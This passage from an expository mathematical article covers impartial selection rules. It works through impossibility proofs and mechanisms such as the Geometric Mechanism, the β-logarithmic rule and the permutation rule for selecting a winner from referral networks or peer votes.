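apart from an amount that vanishes as n grows. If k stays bounded, the probabilities in a large enough group therefore add up to more than 1.

### Step 4: suitable sizes always exist

We still have to find a and b for any weight function that meets the requirement of step 2. To keep the sizes whole numbers, we can lower Q until 1/Q² is a power of 2.

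To find a, start with the size 2/Q² and double it until it reaches 4/Q⁴. The last size is 2/Q² times the first, so by step 2 its weight is larger by a factor that grows faster than n. The number of doublings, d, depends only on Q. If each doubling raised the weight by a factor of at most n^(1/d), d doublings together would raise it by a factor of at most n. In a large enough group, at least one doubling must therefore raise the weight by a factor of more than n^(1/d). Let a be the size just before that doubling.

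With Q = 1/2, for example, the sizes are 8, 16, 32 and 64. At least one of the three doublings raises the weight by more than the cube root of n, so a is 8, 16 or 32.

This choice satisfies condition 4 because f(2a)/f(a) grows without limit. It also satisfies condition 2 for every b ≥ 2a, because b is then more than 2/Q² times the size of an isolated agent's progeny.

We can find b by trying 2a, 3a, 4a and so on. At b = 2a, k is f(2a)/f(2a) = 1. At each candidate, m is the value that k will have at the next one, since adding a to b turns f(b) into f(a + b). Condition 3 therefore holds at any candidate where the next value of k is at least 7 times the square of the current value.

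Suppose no such place exists. Then, starting from 1, the next value of k is below 7, the one after that is below 7 · 7² = 343, and the one after that is below 7 · 343² = 823,543. These bounds rise fast, but they do not depend on n. But by step 2, f(b)/f(2a) must grow faster than n once b reaches 2/Q² times 2a. Only a fixed number of candidates come before that point, so in a large enough group at least one of them must satisfy condition 3.

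The proof uses the first candidate that satisfies condition 3. All earlier candidates fail it, so k is below a bound that depends only on Q. The excess 1/(48k) therefore stays above a fixed positive number while the neglected amounts shrink to 0. In a large enough group the claims add up to more than 1, which contradicts the assumption that the rule has positive quality.

The search stops immediately for weights that are steep everywhere. With the powers P^t and b = 2a, k is 1 and m is (3/2)^t, which reaches 7 when t is about 4.8. Larger groups need larger powers anyway, so m soon reaches 7 as the group grows.

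The search has to go further when the weights rise in jumps. One set of weights that passed the six-agent test gave progenies 2 and 3 equal weight, with almost none for 1 and vastly more for 4 and above. With a = 1 and b = 2, both k and m are 1, so condition 3 fails. With b = 3, k is still 1 but m = f(4)/f(2) is huge. The resulting tree has eight agents, in stars of 3, 3, 1 and 1:

- In F3, three roots have progenies 3, 3 and 2 and therefore equal weights. Each gets about 1/3, which leaves about 2/3 for x₂ in F4.
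- In F5, x₂ keeps 1/2 and x₃ has progeny 4 against 3 for x₁, so x₃ takes nearly all of the other half. It also gets about 1/2 in F6.

The claims of x₂ and x₃ again add up to about 7/6. On the six-agent tree, equal weights for 2 and 3 protected the rule by giving x₁ a share of the probability in F5. When the stars are one agent larger, the jump in weight from 3 to 4 removes that protection.

### Why two isolated agents are needed

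The weight formula from step 1 holds only in forests with at least three roots. Without other agents, F4 and F6 have two roots and the full chain has one, so the formula might not describe a fair rule in these forests.

Babichenko and colleagues solve this by adding two isolated agents, so that every forest in the argument has at least three roots. By condition 2, the added agents have a negligible effect. One isolated agent would be enough for the contradiction alone, because F4 and F6, which supply the two claims that together exceed 1, would then have three roots each. By strategy-proofness, those claims also hold in the full chain, whatever the rule does with the chain's roots.

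A large group always has spare agents for this. The sizes found in step 4 stay below a bound that depends only on Q, so the four stars take up a smaller share of the group as n grows.

### Whether monotonicity is necessary

The proof uses monotonicity only in step 3, where it guarantees that k is at least 1, that f(2b) is at least f(a + b), and that a root with progeny a is negligible compared with one with progeny b or more.

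Without it, f could fall between two close sizes. Step 2 still prevents a fall between sizes that differ by a factor of more than 1/Q, at least in large groups, because the larger size needs far more weight. For closer sizes, the argument doesn't rule out a fall that lets the claims fit.

Babichenko and colleagues state their intermediate theorem for all exact and strategy-proof rules with a weight function, without mentioning monotonicity. But their proof uses the lemma from step 3, which depends on the monotonicity of a fair rule. So they do not show that a strategy-proof, exact and proportional rule must have zero quality if it is not monotone.

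### How large a group has to be

Quality is a limit as n grows, so the theorem gives neither a bound for a particular group size nor the rate at which the guarantee declines.

The proof implies somewhat more than a statement about limits. For every positive Q, there is a group size beyond which no strategy-proof, fair and exact rule can guarantee a ratio of Q, even if the organiser designs a new rule for each size. This is because each step applies to a single group size, and the required size n depends only on Q.

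That size may be enormous. With Q = 1/2, the candidates for b run from 2a to 15a. If condition 3 failed at all of them, f(16a)/f(2a) could still be almost 7^16,383, which has nearly 14,000 digits, so the contradiction with step 2 is certain only when n has thousands of digits.

This is because the proof allows for very strange weight functions. Particular rules can fail in much smaller groups, as the leftover rule does. But the theorem does not exclude a carefully designed fair and exact rule that works well for a department of forty or a network of a million users. An organiser with a fixed group would need a separate calculation to find out whether such a rule exists.

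### Rules that are fair only in the limit

The theorem does not directly cover rules that are fair only in the limit, which may give some agents no chance. Babichenko and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the following reasoning extends their result to it.

Suppose first that strategy-proof, fair and exact rules approximate the original rule. For each n there are only finitely many forests, so we can choose an approximating rule whose probabilities all lie within 1/n² of the original ones. The winner's expected progeny, as a share of the largest, then changes by at most 1/n. Combining the chosen rules, one for each n, gives a strictly fair rule with the same quality as the original, and by the theorem this quality is 0.

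If the approximating rules are not exact, we cannot apply the theorem to them, and scaling their probabilities up to a total of 1 could break strategy-proofness. But we can adapt the proof if the rule they approximate is both strategy-proof and exact. The comparison of ratios in step 1 uses only proportionality, so the approximating rules still have a weight function. For any given n, we can choose an approximating rule that is as close to exact and strategy-proof as we like. For a given Q, the excess in step 3 stays above a fixed positive number, so small enough errors cannot cancel it. A strategy-proof and exact rule that is fair only in the limit must therefore have zero quality too.

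By similar reasoning, a fair rule with positive quality cannot be almost exact. Suppose a strategy-proof and fair rule selects no one with probability at most δ in every forest. Following δ through the six forests lowers the total of the two claims by less than 3δ, so in large groups they still add up to at least about

1 + 1/(48k) − 3δ.

The total cannot exceed 1, so δ must be at least about 1/(144k). Since k is bounded for a given Q, any fair rule with a guarantee of Q must leave the prize unawarded with at least some fixed probability, however large the group. The bound is tiny when k is large, while the logarithmic rule withholds the prize half the time on some forests, so there may be fair rules that come much closer to always choosing someone.

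## Better guarantees when agents can only hide links

The impossibility proof assumes that agents can report links that don't exist. Some organisers can prevent this. For example, if a firm accepts a referral only with a code issued by the referrer, a customer can leave out the code but can't invent one. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in 2021 and found a rule that guarantees 1/2, compared with about 0.36 for the logarithmic rule.

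### Strategy-proofness as an inequality

In their model, an agent may have several out-links, just as a paper may cite several others, but the links still form no cycles. The progeny of x counts everyone who leads to x by any route, and counts each of them once. An agent can hide some or all of its links but can't add any. A rule M is strategy-proof if

M(x; G) ≥ M(x; G′)

whenever G′ is the network G with some of x's out-links removed.

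When agents can add links as well as hide them, an agent's chance of selection must be the same whichever report it makes, because either report could be the true one. If agents can only hide links, an agent without links has only one possible report, so the rule may give it a lower chance than it would have with a link.

Because agents can hide links but cannot invent them, the organiser can give an agent with links more than it would get without them, without giving anyone a reason to lie. The 4/5 ceiling still holds, because its proof only requires that the centre of one star can hide its link to the other.

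The influential set now consists of the agents who would rank first if all their own out-links were removed. Its members still lie on a single path. If an influential agent had no path to a higher-ranked agent, removing its out-links would not change the higher-ranked agent's progeny, and that agent would still rank above it. Each member also still has at least half the largest progeny.

Unlike in a forest, the path can skip agents. Suppose s has progeny 10 and links to both k and r, while k links to r, and r has one other recruit. Then k has progeny 11 and r has 13. If k drops its link, r keeps the ten agents who reach it through s and still leads k by 12 to 11, so k is not influential. But s is influential, because if it drops its links, r has only 3 to its 10.

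### A different meaning of "fair"

Zhang and colleagues also require fairness, but they use their own definition. The top-ranked agent must have the same chance of being selected in two networks if the influential set and the network formed by its progeny are the same in both. Zhao and colleagues call this "a quite weak property" in their 2023 paper on selecting one or two influential agents.

Under their definition of fairness, even a rule that always selects Alice is fair. If Alice ranks first, her chance of selection is 1 in both networks, and if another agent ranks first, that agent's chance is 0 in both. This rule is not fair in the sense used so far, which requires a rule to be monotone and proportional, because Alice and another root with equal progeny would have unequal chances.

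Zhang and colleagues' 2021 condition can also be the stricter one. Suppose some isolated agents form a small tree that does not change the influential set. A proportional rule may then lower the leading root's chance, as long as the roots' progenies still determine the ratios between their chances. Under the 2021 condition, that chance may not change. Neither kind of fairness therefore implies the other. Below, "fair" keeps its earlier meaning, and "leader-fair" refers to the 2021 condition.

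### The Geometric Mechanism

Zhang and colleagues propose the Geometric Mechanism, which uses only the order of the influential agents. The lowest agent on the path gets probability 1/2, the next gets 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on up to the top-ranked agent. With k influential agents, the rule selects no one with probability 1/2^k.

For example, suppose the centre of a star of three links to an otherwise isolated agent. The centre has progeny 3 and the root has 4, and both are influential. The centre wins with probability 1/2 and the root with probability 1/4, so the ratio of the winner's expected progeny to the largest is

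(3 · 1/2 + 4 · 1/4) / 4 = 5/8.

An agent's chance of being selected depends only on how many influential agents are below it. Hiding links can't reduce this number, because the agents below keep their own progeny and nobody else's progeny grows. Hiding links can bring new agents into the influential set, but each new one below the agent who hid the links halves that agent's chance. An agent outside the set can't enter it by hiding its links, because the test for membership already removes them all.

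The rule guarantees a ratio of at least 1/2. Every possible winner has at least half the largest progeny, P\*, and the rule selects someone with probability 1 − 1/2^k, which contributes at least ½(1 − 1/2^k) to the ratio. The top-ranked agent has the full P\* and wins with probability 1/2^k, so its extra half adds ½ · 1/2^k. The two terms sum to 1/2. The rule can't guarantee more than this, because in a single star the centre is the only influential agent and wins half the time.

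### Where the figure of 0.59 comes from

Zhang and colleagues also give an upper bound of 1/(1 + ln 2), or about 0.59, for rules that are both strategy-proof and leader-fair. They derive it from a long path on which the rule has to do equally well wherever the path is cut.

Let c₀ be the centre of a star of h agents, and let a chain c₁, c₂, … extend the star so that the progenies of c₀, c₁, c₂, … run from h to 2h − 1. Let F_k be the network in which the chain stops at c_k and the agents further up are isolated. The influential agents in F_k are c₀ to c_k. Let p_k be the chance that the root c_k is selected in F_k.

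If c_j drops its link in a longer chain, it becomes the top-ranked root. Its progeny forms the same network as in F_j, and the influential set is the same, so by leader-fairness c_j has chance p_j whatever the rest of the chain looks like. Suppose for now that each agent has the same chance with its link as without it. Then c_j has chance p_j in each of these networks that contains its link.

To achieve a ratio of r in F₀, the rule must select the centre of the star with probability at least r, ignoring the outer agents, whose progeny is negligible when h is large. In F_k it needs

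p₀ · h + p₁ · (h + 1) + … + p_k · (h + k) ≥ r(h + k).

The cheapest way to meet these conditions is to meet each one exactly. Giving an agent more than it needs uses probability that would have contributed more at a higher agent. If we subtract each condition from the next, we get p_k(h + k) = r, so p_k = r/(h + k). The probabilities in the longest chain then add up to

r + r · [1/(h + 1) + 1/(h + 2) + … + 1/(2h − 1)].

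As h grows, the sum in brackets approaches ln 2. Since the total can't exceed 1, r is at most 1/(1 + ln 2). If we measure progeny as a share x of the largest, the rule puts probability r at exactly x = 1/2 and spreads the rest above it with density r/x.

### The β-logarithmic rule

In 2023 Zhao and colleagues presented a rule that reaches this figure. It is a variant of the logarithmic rule with a parameter β. As before, let a₁ be the lowest influential agent, with a₂, a₃ and so on above it. The rule gives

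- β to a₁;
- (1 − β) log₂(P(a_i)/P(a_{i−1})) to every other influential agent a_i;
- 0 to everyone else.

The logarithms telescope, and P(a₁) is at least half of P\*, so the total is at most β + (1 − β) = 1.

With β = 1/2, this is almost the rule from 2020. The only difference is that the lowest influential agent always gets the full 1/2, even if another agent would become influential without its link.

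Strategy-proofness requires β to be at least 1/2. Suppose x links to r and has two recruits, y and w, and y has one recruit of its own. Then r has progeny 5, x has 4 and y has 2. Agent x is the lowest influential agent, because r would still have 3 if y dropped its link, so x gets β. If x hides its link, it becomes the root. If y then dropped its own link, x and y would tie at 2. When y comes first in the tie-breaking order, y is therefore influential, and x gets

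(1 − β) log₂(4/2) = 1 − β.

With β = 0.4, x would raise its chance from 0.4 to 0.6 by hiding the link. No agent in x's position can get more than 1 − β this way, because any influential agent below it has at least half the largest remaining progeny. Such an agent therefore gains nothing by hiding links when β is at least 1 − β. Agents higher on the path can't gain either, because the next influential agent down stays in the set.

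To find the best β, let t = P(a₁)/P\*, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The integral that gave the guarantee of the logarithmic rule also works here, and the ratio is at least

βt + (1 − β)(1 − t)/ln 2.

This expression is linear in t, so it is smallest at one of the two ends. At t = 1 it equals β, which is also the ratio when only one agent is influential. At t = 1/2 it equals half of β + (1 − β)/ln 2. The first value rises with β and the second falls, and they meet when β = (1 − β)/ln 2, which gives

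β = 1/(1 + ln 2) ≈ 0.59.

For this β, the bound is the same for every t. On the long path, the rule produces the same lump and density found above. With β = 1/2, the guarantee would be 1/2, so most of the improvement over 0.36 comes from letting the lowest agent keep its full share.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the rule with four influential agents whose progenies are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The rule selects them with probabilities 0.59, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 respectively, and selects no one about 8% of the time. The ratio is about 0.62.

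### If agents could also add links

The three rules differ on the tree where agents a, b, c and d lie on a path and have progenies of 4, 7, 9 and 10 respectively. Agent a is not influential in this tree, but it would be if b had no link.

| | Progeny | Logarithmic rule | Geometric Mechanism | β-logarithmic rule, β ≈ 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 7 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.591 |
| c | 9 | 0.181 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
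| d (root) | 10 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| No one | – | 0.339 | 0.125 | 0.199 |
| Winner's expected progeny | – | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Chance of b without its link | – | 0.404 | 0.250 | 0.331 |

The Geometric Mechanism does best here, although its guarantee is lower than the β-logarithmic rule's. The last row shows why both newer rules depend on the ban on inventing links. If b had no referrer, falsely claiming that c had referred it would raise its chance of selection from 0.25 to 0.5 under the Geometric Mechanism, or from 0.33 to 0.59 under the β-logarithmic rule. It would gain nothing under the logarithmic rule.

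An organiser should therefore use the newer rules only if it can verify the links that agents report. In a social network where anyone can follow anyone, an agent could easily create a link in order to win.

### Beating 0.59 on forests

The argument for the ceiling relies on an agent's chance being the same with and without its link. That is true by definition if agents can add links as well as hide them. If they can only hide links, an agent may have a higher chance with its link, so the argument no longer holds.

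On the long path, for example, a rule could give 2/3 to the lowest influential agent and 1/3 to the agent just below the root. If the path has only one influential agent, that agent gets 2/3. Nobody on the path gains by hiding a link. The lowest agent would get at most the same 2/3, while any other agent would become a root with an influential agent below it and get nothing. In the longest chain the ratio is about

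2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3,

and it is no lower when the chain is cut.

This simple rule fails on other trees. If the only influential agent below the root has half the root's progeny, that agent gets everything and the ratio is 1/2. But we can repair it for all forests by giving the root something when there is a large gap below it:

- The lowest influential agent gets 0.6.
- Every other influential agent gets 0.2 if the next one down has at most 70% of its progeny, 0.1 if the next one has more than 70% but at most 80%, and nothing otherwise.
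- If there are at least two influential agents, the one just below the root also gets all the remaining probability.

The progenies on the path differ by at most a factor of two, so there can be only a few large gaps. The amounts in the second step therefore add up to at most 0.3, and the probabilities total at most 1. No agent gains by hiding its link. An agent above the bottom who does so keeps its 0.2, 0.1 or nothing, and loses any remaining probability it was getting. The lowest agent gets at least 0.6 if it shows its link, and either 0.6 or at most 0.2 if it hides it.

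This rule guarantees a ratio of 0.6 on every forest. The ratio is exactly 0.6 when there is a single influential agent. It is also 0.6 when the root has one influential agent below it with half the root's progeny, since 0.8 · 1/2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the path rises in tiny steps, the ratio is about 0.7. No other combination of gaps gives a ratio below 0.6. The rule is also leader-fair, because the root's chance depends only on the influential set and on the root's own progeny.

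The improvement over 0.59 is small, but it shows that 1/(1 + ln 2) is not a ceiling for forests when agents can only hide links. It could still be a ceiling for networks where agents have several out-links, the setting Zhang and colleagues study. The repaired rule is not strategy-proof there, because an agent that links both to the root and to someone in between could hide the second link, move into the place just below the root, and collect the remaining probability. A proof of the ceiling would have to use such networks, because the long path and its cuts are all forests. Zhao and colleagues' claim that no strategy-proof and leader-fair rule has a better guarantee than theirs also depends on whether the ceiling holds for these networks.

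Zhang and colleagues conjectured that dropping leader-fairness would not raise the ceiling, and Zhao and colleagues still treated this as unproved in 2023. The repaired rule disproves the conjecture when every agent has at most one out-link. The question seems to remain open when agents can have several out-links, and the only ceiling derived here without assuming either kind of fairness is 4/5.

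### Always awarding the prize

Neither of the newer rules is exact. On a star, the Geometric Mechanism selects no one half the time, and the β-logarithmic rule selects no one about 41% of the time. Both are therefore consistent with the theorem that a strategy-proof, fair and exact rule has zero quality. Babichenko and colleagues proved that theorem for agents who can add and hide links. However, it does not hold on forests if agents can only hide links.

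We can show this by modifying one of the strictly fair rules that approximate the logarithmic rule. If the forest has at least one link, the roots keep their chances, and the agents who have an out-link share all the unused probability equally. If there are no links, every agent gets probability 1/n.

The new rule is exact. It is still fair, because fairness compares only roots, and the ratios between their chances of selection have not changed. In the forest without links, all roots have the same progeny and the same chance. The added probability can only raise the winner's expected progeny, so the quality is still at least 1/ln 16, or about 0.36.

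Hiding a link doesn't help anyone either. An agent with a link has at least the chance that the original rule gives it, and exactly that chance if it hides the link while other links remain. An agent with the only link in the forest has a chance of about 1/2, because it receives all the unused probability, but only 1/n if it hides the link.

The impossibility proof relies on giving agents with out-links exactly their claims and leaving the remaining probability to the roots. On the six-agent tree and its four-star versions, this makes the claims add up to more than 1. The proof fails when agents can't invent links, because the organiser can then give some of the remaining probability to agents below the roots without creating new claims.

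The prize may then go to someone with little support. On a star of a hundred agents, the new rule selects the centre about half the time and otherwise selects one of the 99 outer agents, each of whom has progeny 1. An organiser could reduce this problem on other forests by giving the unused probability to the agent with the largest progeny among those with an out-link, but this doesn't help on a star because all the outer agents tie.

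## The same conflict when agents are judged by votes

Most groups that choose one of their own members count votes, not recruits. An agent's standing is then the number of others who vote for it, and all votes count equally, however popular the voter is. Candidates who vote still have a reason to lie. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the award for the best men's footballer of 2021, in which the captains of national teams voted. Robert Lewandowski, who had voted for Lionel Messi, won with 48 votes. Messi came second with 44 and had not voted for Lewandowski.

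If fairness compares all agents by their vote counts, the conflict between strategy-proofness, fairness and exactness is worse than on forests, even though a vote adds only one to an agent's count and a single link in a forest can account for half the largest progeny. The proof is also much shorter than for forests.

### If only the counts matter

Let v(x) be the number of votes for agent x, and suppose the ratio of any two agents' chances depends only on their vote counts. In a group of four or more, any two agents can occur alongside a third who has no votes. The comparison that gave weights to the roots of a forest therefore works here too, and gives every vote count v a weight g(v). If someone always wins,

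M(x) = g(v(x)) / [sum of g(v(y)) over all agents y].

Agents cannot vote for themselves, so x's ballot does not affect the numerator. Under strategy-proofness, it cannot affect the denominator either.

Suppose first that agents may vote for as many others as they like. If x adds a vote for y, who had b votes, only y's term in the denominator changes, so g(b + 1) = g(b). This holds for every b from 0 to n − 2, so all weights are equal and the only possible rule is the uniform lottery.

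If everyone must vote for exactly one other agent, x can only move its vote. Say it moves from y, who had b + 1 votes, to z, who had none. The denominator stays the same only if

g(b + 1) + g(0) = g(b) + g(1).

Each extra vote therefore adds the same amount to the weight, g(1) − g(0), so g is linear. The total number of votes is always n, which gives

M(x) = (1 − λ) · 1/n + λ · v(x)/n

for some fixed number λ. If more votes may never mean a lower chance, λ lies between 0 and 1. The organiser then holds a uniform lottery with probability 1 − λ, and otherwise draws one ballot at random and gives the prize to the agent it names. Drawing a ballot every time (λ = 1) is fair only in the limit, because agents without votes then have no chance.

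The random ballot is strategy-proof, since nobody's own ballot can name them, but it guarantees almost nothing in a large group. Suppose there are 10,000 voters, one agent has 100 votes and 9,900 others have one each. The winner's expected number of votes is

(100 · 100 + 9,900 · 1) / 10,000 = 1.99,

against a possible 100. In a group of n, the worst case is a leader with about √n votes, where the ratio is about 2/√n. Mixing in the uniform lottery does not help, because its winner has one vote on average and the random ballot's winner never has fewer than that. Every strategy-proof, fair and exact rule for votes therefore has zero quality.

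The random ballot does better in very small groups. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) show in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that it guarantees a ratio of 1/2 + 1/n for up to five agents, which is 0.7 for a group of five.

Sometimes awarding no prize lets an organiser keep both fairness and a positive guarantee on forests, but not when agents are judged by votes. Without exactness, agent x's chance is g(v(x)) times a factor t that may depend on all the ballots. Changing x's ballot changes neither its chance nor its vote count, so it cannot change t. Any set of ballots can be turned into any other by changing one ballot at a time, so t is constant and an agent's chance depends only on its own vote count. Among 10,000 voters, a hundred agents could have 100 votes each, so 100 votes can give a chance of at most 1/100. Likewise, all 10,000 could have one vote each,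 so one vote can give at most 1/10,000. The expected count in the example is therefore at most 1.99 under any such rule.

The result is harsher because the fairness condition is stronger. On forests, the condition compares only roots, which have no out-link. With votes, it compares all agents, including those whose own votes helped the rival they are compared with.

*Symmetry and impartial lotteries* (Mackenzie, 2015) characterises, for single votes, the strategy-proof lotteries that treat agents alike as voters and, separately, those that treat them alike as candidates. A rule that always selects Alice, for example, treats all voters alike but not all candidates. Every rule in either class is a lottery over a finite set of simple rules. The derivation above covers a narrower case, because chances that depend only on vote counts treat agents alike in both roles. The paper also gives the first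 axiomatic characterisation of the random ballot, usually called uniform random dictatorship.

### The permutation rule

Giving up proportionality allows a much better guarantee. Alon and colleagues proposed a rule that splits the agents at random into two halves and selects the agent in one half who has the most votes from the other. It guarantees a ratio of 1/4. If there is only one vote, for instance, it counts only when the nominee is in the half from which the winner is chosen and the voter is in the other, which happens a quarter of the time.

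Fischer and Klimm doubled this figure with the permutation rule, which always selects someone:

1. Put the agents in random order. The first is the provisional winner, with a score of 0.
2. Take the next agent and count its votes from agents earlier in the order, ignoring the provisional winner's ballot.
3. If this count is at least the provisional winner's score, the new agent takes over. Its score now also includes the vote of the agent it has displaced, if that agent voted for it.
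4. Repeat until the last agent. Whoever is then the provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose Ann, Cal and Dee vote for Bob, and Bob votes for Cal. If the order is Ann, Cal, Bob, Dee, then Cal displaces Ann because they are tied at 0 votes. Bob has one vote from Ann, which is enough to displace Cal. Cal's vote then raises Bob's score to 2. Dee has no votes, so Bob wins.

Bob loses only if he comes first, because the next agent then displaces him, his vote starts to count, and Cal wins. Bob therefore wins with probability 3/4 and Cal with 1/4. If Bob voted for Ann instead, she would win in Cal's place, but Bob's chance of winning would still be 3/4. The rule is strategy-proof because it uses an agent's ballot only after that agent can no longer win.

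In this small group, the random ballot gives exactly the same chances. In the group of 10,000, the permutation rule does far better. The number of the leader's 100 votes that come from earlier agents is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The leader is certain to win if at least 2 votes come from earlier agents, because nobody else has more than one vote. The leader therefore wins with probability at least 99/101, or about 98%.

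The guarantee of 1/2 holds because no agent has more votes from earlier agents than the winner does. When an agent with s such votes comes up, the rule ignores at most one ballot, so it counts at least s − 1 of them. If the provisional winner's score is below s, the new agent takes over with a score of s. Either way, the provisional winner now has a score of at least s, and that score never falls later. An agent with the highest total number of votes, Δ, receives Δ/2 votes from earlier agents on average, because each of its voters comes before it with probability 1/2. The winner therefore has at least Δ/2 votes on average.

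No strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than 1/2 if agents may abstain. Suppose x and y vote for each other and nobody else votes. At least one of them, say y, wins with probability at most 1/2. If y withdraws its vote, strategy-proofness means its chance of winning stays the same, although y is now the only agent with any votes. This argument also covers rules that may withhold the prize, so requiring exactness does not lower the best guarantee for votes.

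The permutation rule violates proportionality even when only one vote is cast. If x votes for y and nobody else votes, y wins with probability 1/2. Otherwise all scores stay at 0 and the last agent in the order wins. In a group of 100 agents, x then has a 1% chance of winning, the same as if it had abstained, while each of the 98 others has a 0.5% chance. x is therefore twice as likely to win as each of those 98 agents, although none of them, nor x, received a vote.

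The ceiling of 1/2 comes from elections with very few votes. When the leader has many votes, the permutation rule's guarantee approaches 3/4, and Fischer and Klimm mention a later rule by Bousquet and others whose guarantee approaches 1. On forests, by contrast, the ceiling remains 4/5 however large the network is.

### When everyone casts exactly one vote

Compulsory single votes rule out the worst cases. If nobody has more than one vote, everyone has exactly one and any winner is as good as any other. Fischer and Klimm showed that the permutation rule guarantees at least 67/108, or about 0.62, in this setting, and that it cannot guarantee more than 2/3. In 2023 Cembrano and colleagues proved that the true figure is 2/3. If the leader has Δ votes and Δ is even, the guarantee is

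(3Δ + 2) / (4Δ + 4),

which is 2/3 for two votes, 0.7 for four, and approaches 3/4 as Δ grows. For odd Δ above 1, it is the same as for Δ − 1.

The worst case is a leader with two votes in a large group where many others have one. The leader is sure to win only if both its voters come before it in the order, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise the winner is almost always someone with one vote, so the ratio is close to (2 · 1/3 + 1 · 2/3)/2 = 2/3.

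The best guarantee known is only slightly higher, at 2105/3147 (about 0.669). Cembrano and colleagues reach it by using the random ballot for groups of up to five. In larger groups, they use the permutation rule about 79% of the time and otherwise a modified version of an older rule, plurality with runner-up.

Plurality with runner-up resembles the logarithmic rule. It ranks agents by votes, breaks ties at random, and selects the top agent with probability 1/2. It gives the other 1/2 to the second agent if that agent would come first without its own ballot, and otherwise to no one. The 2023 version raises the top agent's chance to 3/4 if that agent would lead every other agent by at least two votes without its own ballot. The probabilities for a single tie-breaking order can then add up to 5/4, but averaging over the order and its reverse keeps the total at or below 1. To make the rule exact,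 the organiser gives any unused probability to a randomly drawn agent whose ballot does not count, as on forests.

No rule can guarantee more than 3/4 in groups of four or more, as the following example shows. Let x and y vote for each other and have one further vote each, while nobody else has more than one. At least one of the two, say y, wins with probability at most 1/2. If y moves its vote to someone with no votes, y is the only agent with two votes, but its chance of winning is still at most 1/2. The ratio is therefore at most (2 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/2)/2 = 3/4.

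Cembrano and colleagues lower this ceiling by also accounting for the chances that other agents must have. For n agents, with n at least 6, their bound is

(3n³ − 19n² + 30n − 4) / (4n(n − 2)(n − 4)).

The bound is lowest for seven agents, at 76/105 (about 0.724), so no rule can guarantee more than that for groups of every size. For a hundred agents the bound is about 0.7475, and it tends to 3/4 as the group grows, so a rule used only for large groups might still come close to 3/4. The result also corrects a claim by Fischer and Klimm that their earlier bounds, the lowest of which was 35/48, were the best possible for up to nine agents.

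### Rules that use no lottery

Some organisers may not want to leave a prize to chance. If agents may abstain, a rule without a lottery that always selects someone has no positive guarantee. Alon and colleagues show this with the same two agents voting for each other. Without a lottery, at least one of them is certain to lose, and it must still lose after withdrawing its vote.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied the harder case in which everyone must vote for exactly one other agent. They proved that if ballots are unsigned and the organiser looks only at the totals, any strategy-proof rule without a lottery selects the same agent whatever the votes are.

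The proof begins like the derivation for lotteries. An agent can redirect its own vote without affecting whether it wins, so if only the totals matter, whether an agent wins depends only on its own total. If i wins when everyone has one vote, and another agent j wins some other election with s votes, then both must win any election in which i has one vote and j has s. This is a contradiction, because only one agent can win. A lottery avoids it by dividing the probability of winning between them, as the random ballot does. The random ballot works with unsigned slips, but the permutation rule needs to know who cast each vote.

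Holzman and Moulin then considered two modest requirements. Positive unanimity requires that an agent who has everyone else's vote must win, and negative unanimity requires that an agent with no votes must never win. They proved that no strategy-proof rule that always selects someone can meet both, even if it uses a lottery.

Four agents are enough to show how the proof works. As before, we can shuffle the names to make the rule symmetric. Suppose b, c and d vote for a, and a votes for b. By negative unanimity, only a and b can win. To find b's chance, let b vote for c instead, which cannot change it. The votes now run from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, while d still votes for a. In this second election:

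- d has no votes, so its chance is 0.
- c has a chance of 1/4. If it voted for d instead, the votes would form a circle of four, in which everyone has the same chance.
- a has a chance of 1/2. If it voted for c instead, a and c would vote for each other and have one further vote each, while b and d would have none.

This leaves a probability of 1/4 for b, which must have the same chance in the first election. So a wins there with probability only 3/4, although everyone else voted for a. In a group of n, the unanimous favourite wins with probability exactly (n − 1)/n under any symmetric rule of this kind. The random ballot gives the same probability, since the favourite loses only when the organiser draws the favourite's own ballot.

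Without a lottery, the organiser has to decide which requirement to give up. Under majority with default, one of Holzman and Moulin's rules, the organiser names a default winner in advance and ignores that agent's ballot. Any other agent wins with at least n/2 of the remaining votes. If none reaches that threshold, the default agent wins, possibly with no votes. In a variant, one agent's vote determines the default winner. Every winner then has at least one vote, but that agent can never win, even if everyone else votes for it.

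They also describe a more balanced method for seven or more agents, which divides the group into districts. An agent with a majority in its own district becomes a local winner. If there are several local winners, the prize goes to the one with the most votes from agents who are not local winners. The default agent wins without support only if no district produces a majority. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a rule that excludes nobody and never makes a winner lose by gaining a vote must sometimes select an agent with no votes.

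When each agent casts a single vote, the best ratio of the winner's votes to the leader's that a rule without a lottery can guarantee is 1/(n − 1), achieved by always following the same agent's ballot. Cembrano and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the difference in votes between the leader and the winner. Their rule works down from the agents with the most votes and deletes the ballots of those above a threshold. It then selects the agent with the most remaining votes if that number reaches a second, higher threshold, and otherwise selects no one. The winner is never more than √(8n) votes behind the leader, and if no one wins, the leader had at most √(8n) votes. In a group of 10,000, this bound is about 283 votes, whereas majority with default can fall short by about 5,000.

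This approach fails if agents may vote for any number of others. Cembrano and colleagues proved that, in this setting, every strategy-proof rule without a lottery sometimes selects no one or an agent with no votes, even when one agent has everyone else's vote.

### Giving the rule a prediction

Before the vote, an organiser may have some idea of who the leader will be. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) study rules that receive a prediction of the leader, for example from an expert or from a language model that does not take part in the vote. They define a rule's consistency as its guarantee when the prediction is right, and its robustness as the guarantee that holds even when the prediction is wrong. Always selecting the predicted agent gives consistency 1 and robustness 0.

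Their rule adapts the permutation rule. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 that sets its place in the order, except that the predicted agent gets a fixed number ρ of at least 1/2. A higher ρ puts the predicted agent later, so more of the votes for it count. If the prediction is right, each of the leader's voters comes earlier with probability ρ, which gives a consistency of ρ. If the prediction is wrong, the predicted agent may have voted for the true leader, and that vote comes early enough to count with probability only 1 − ρ, which gives a robustness of 1 − ρ.

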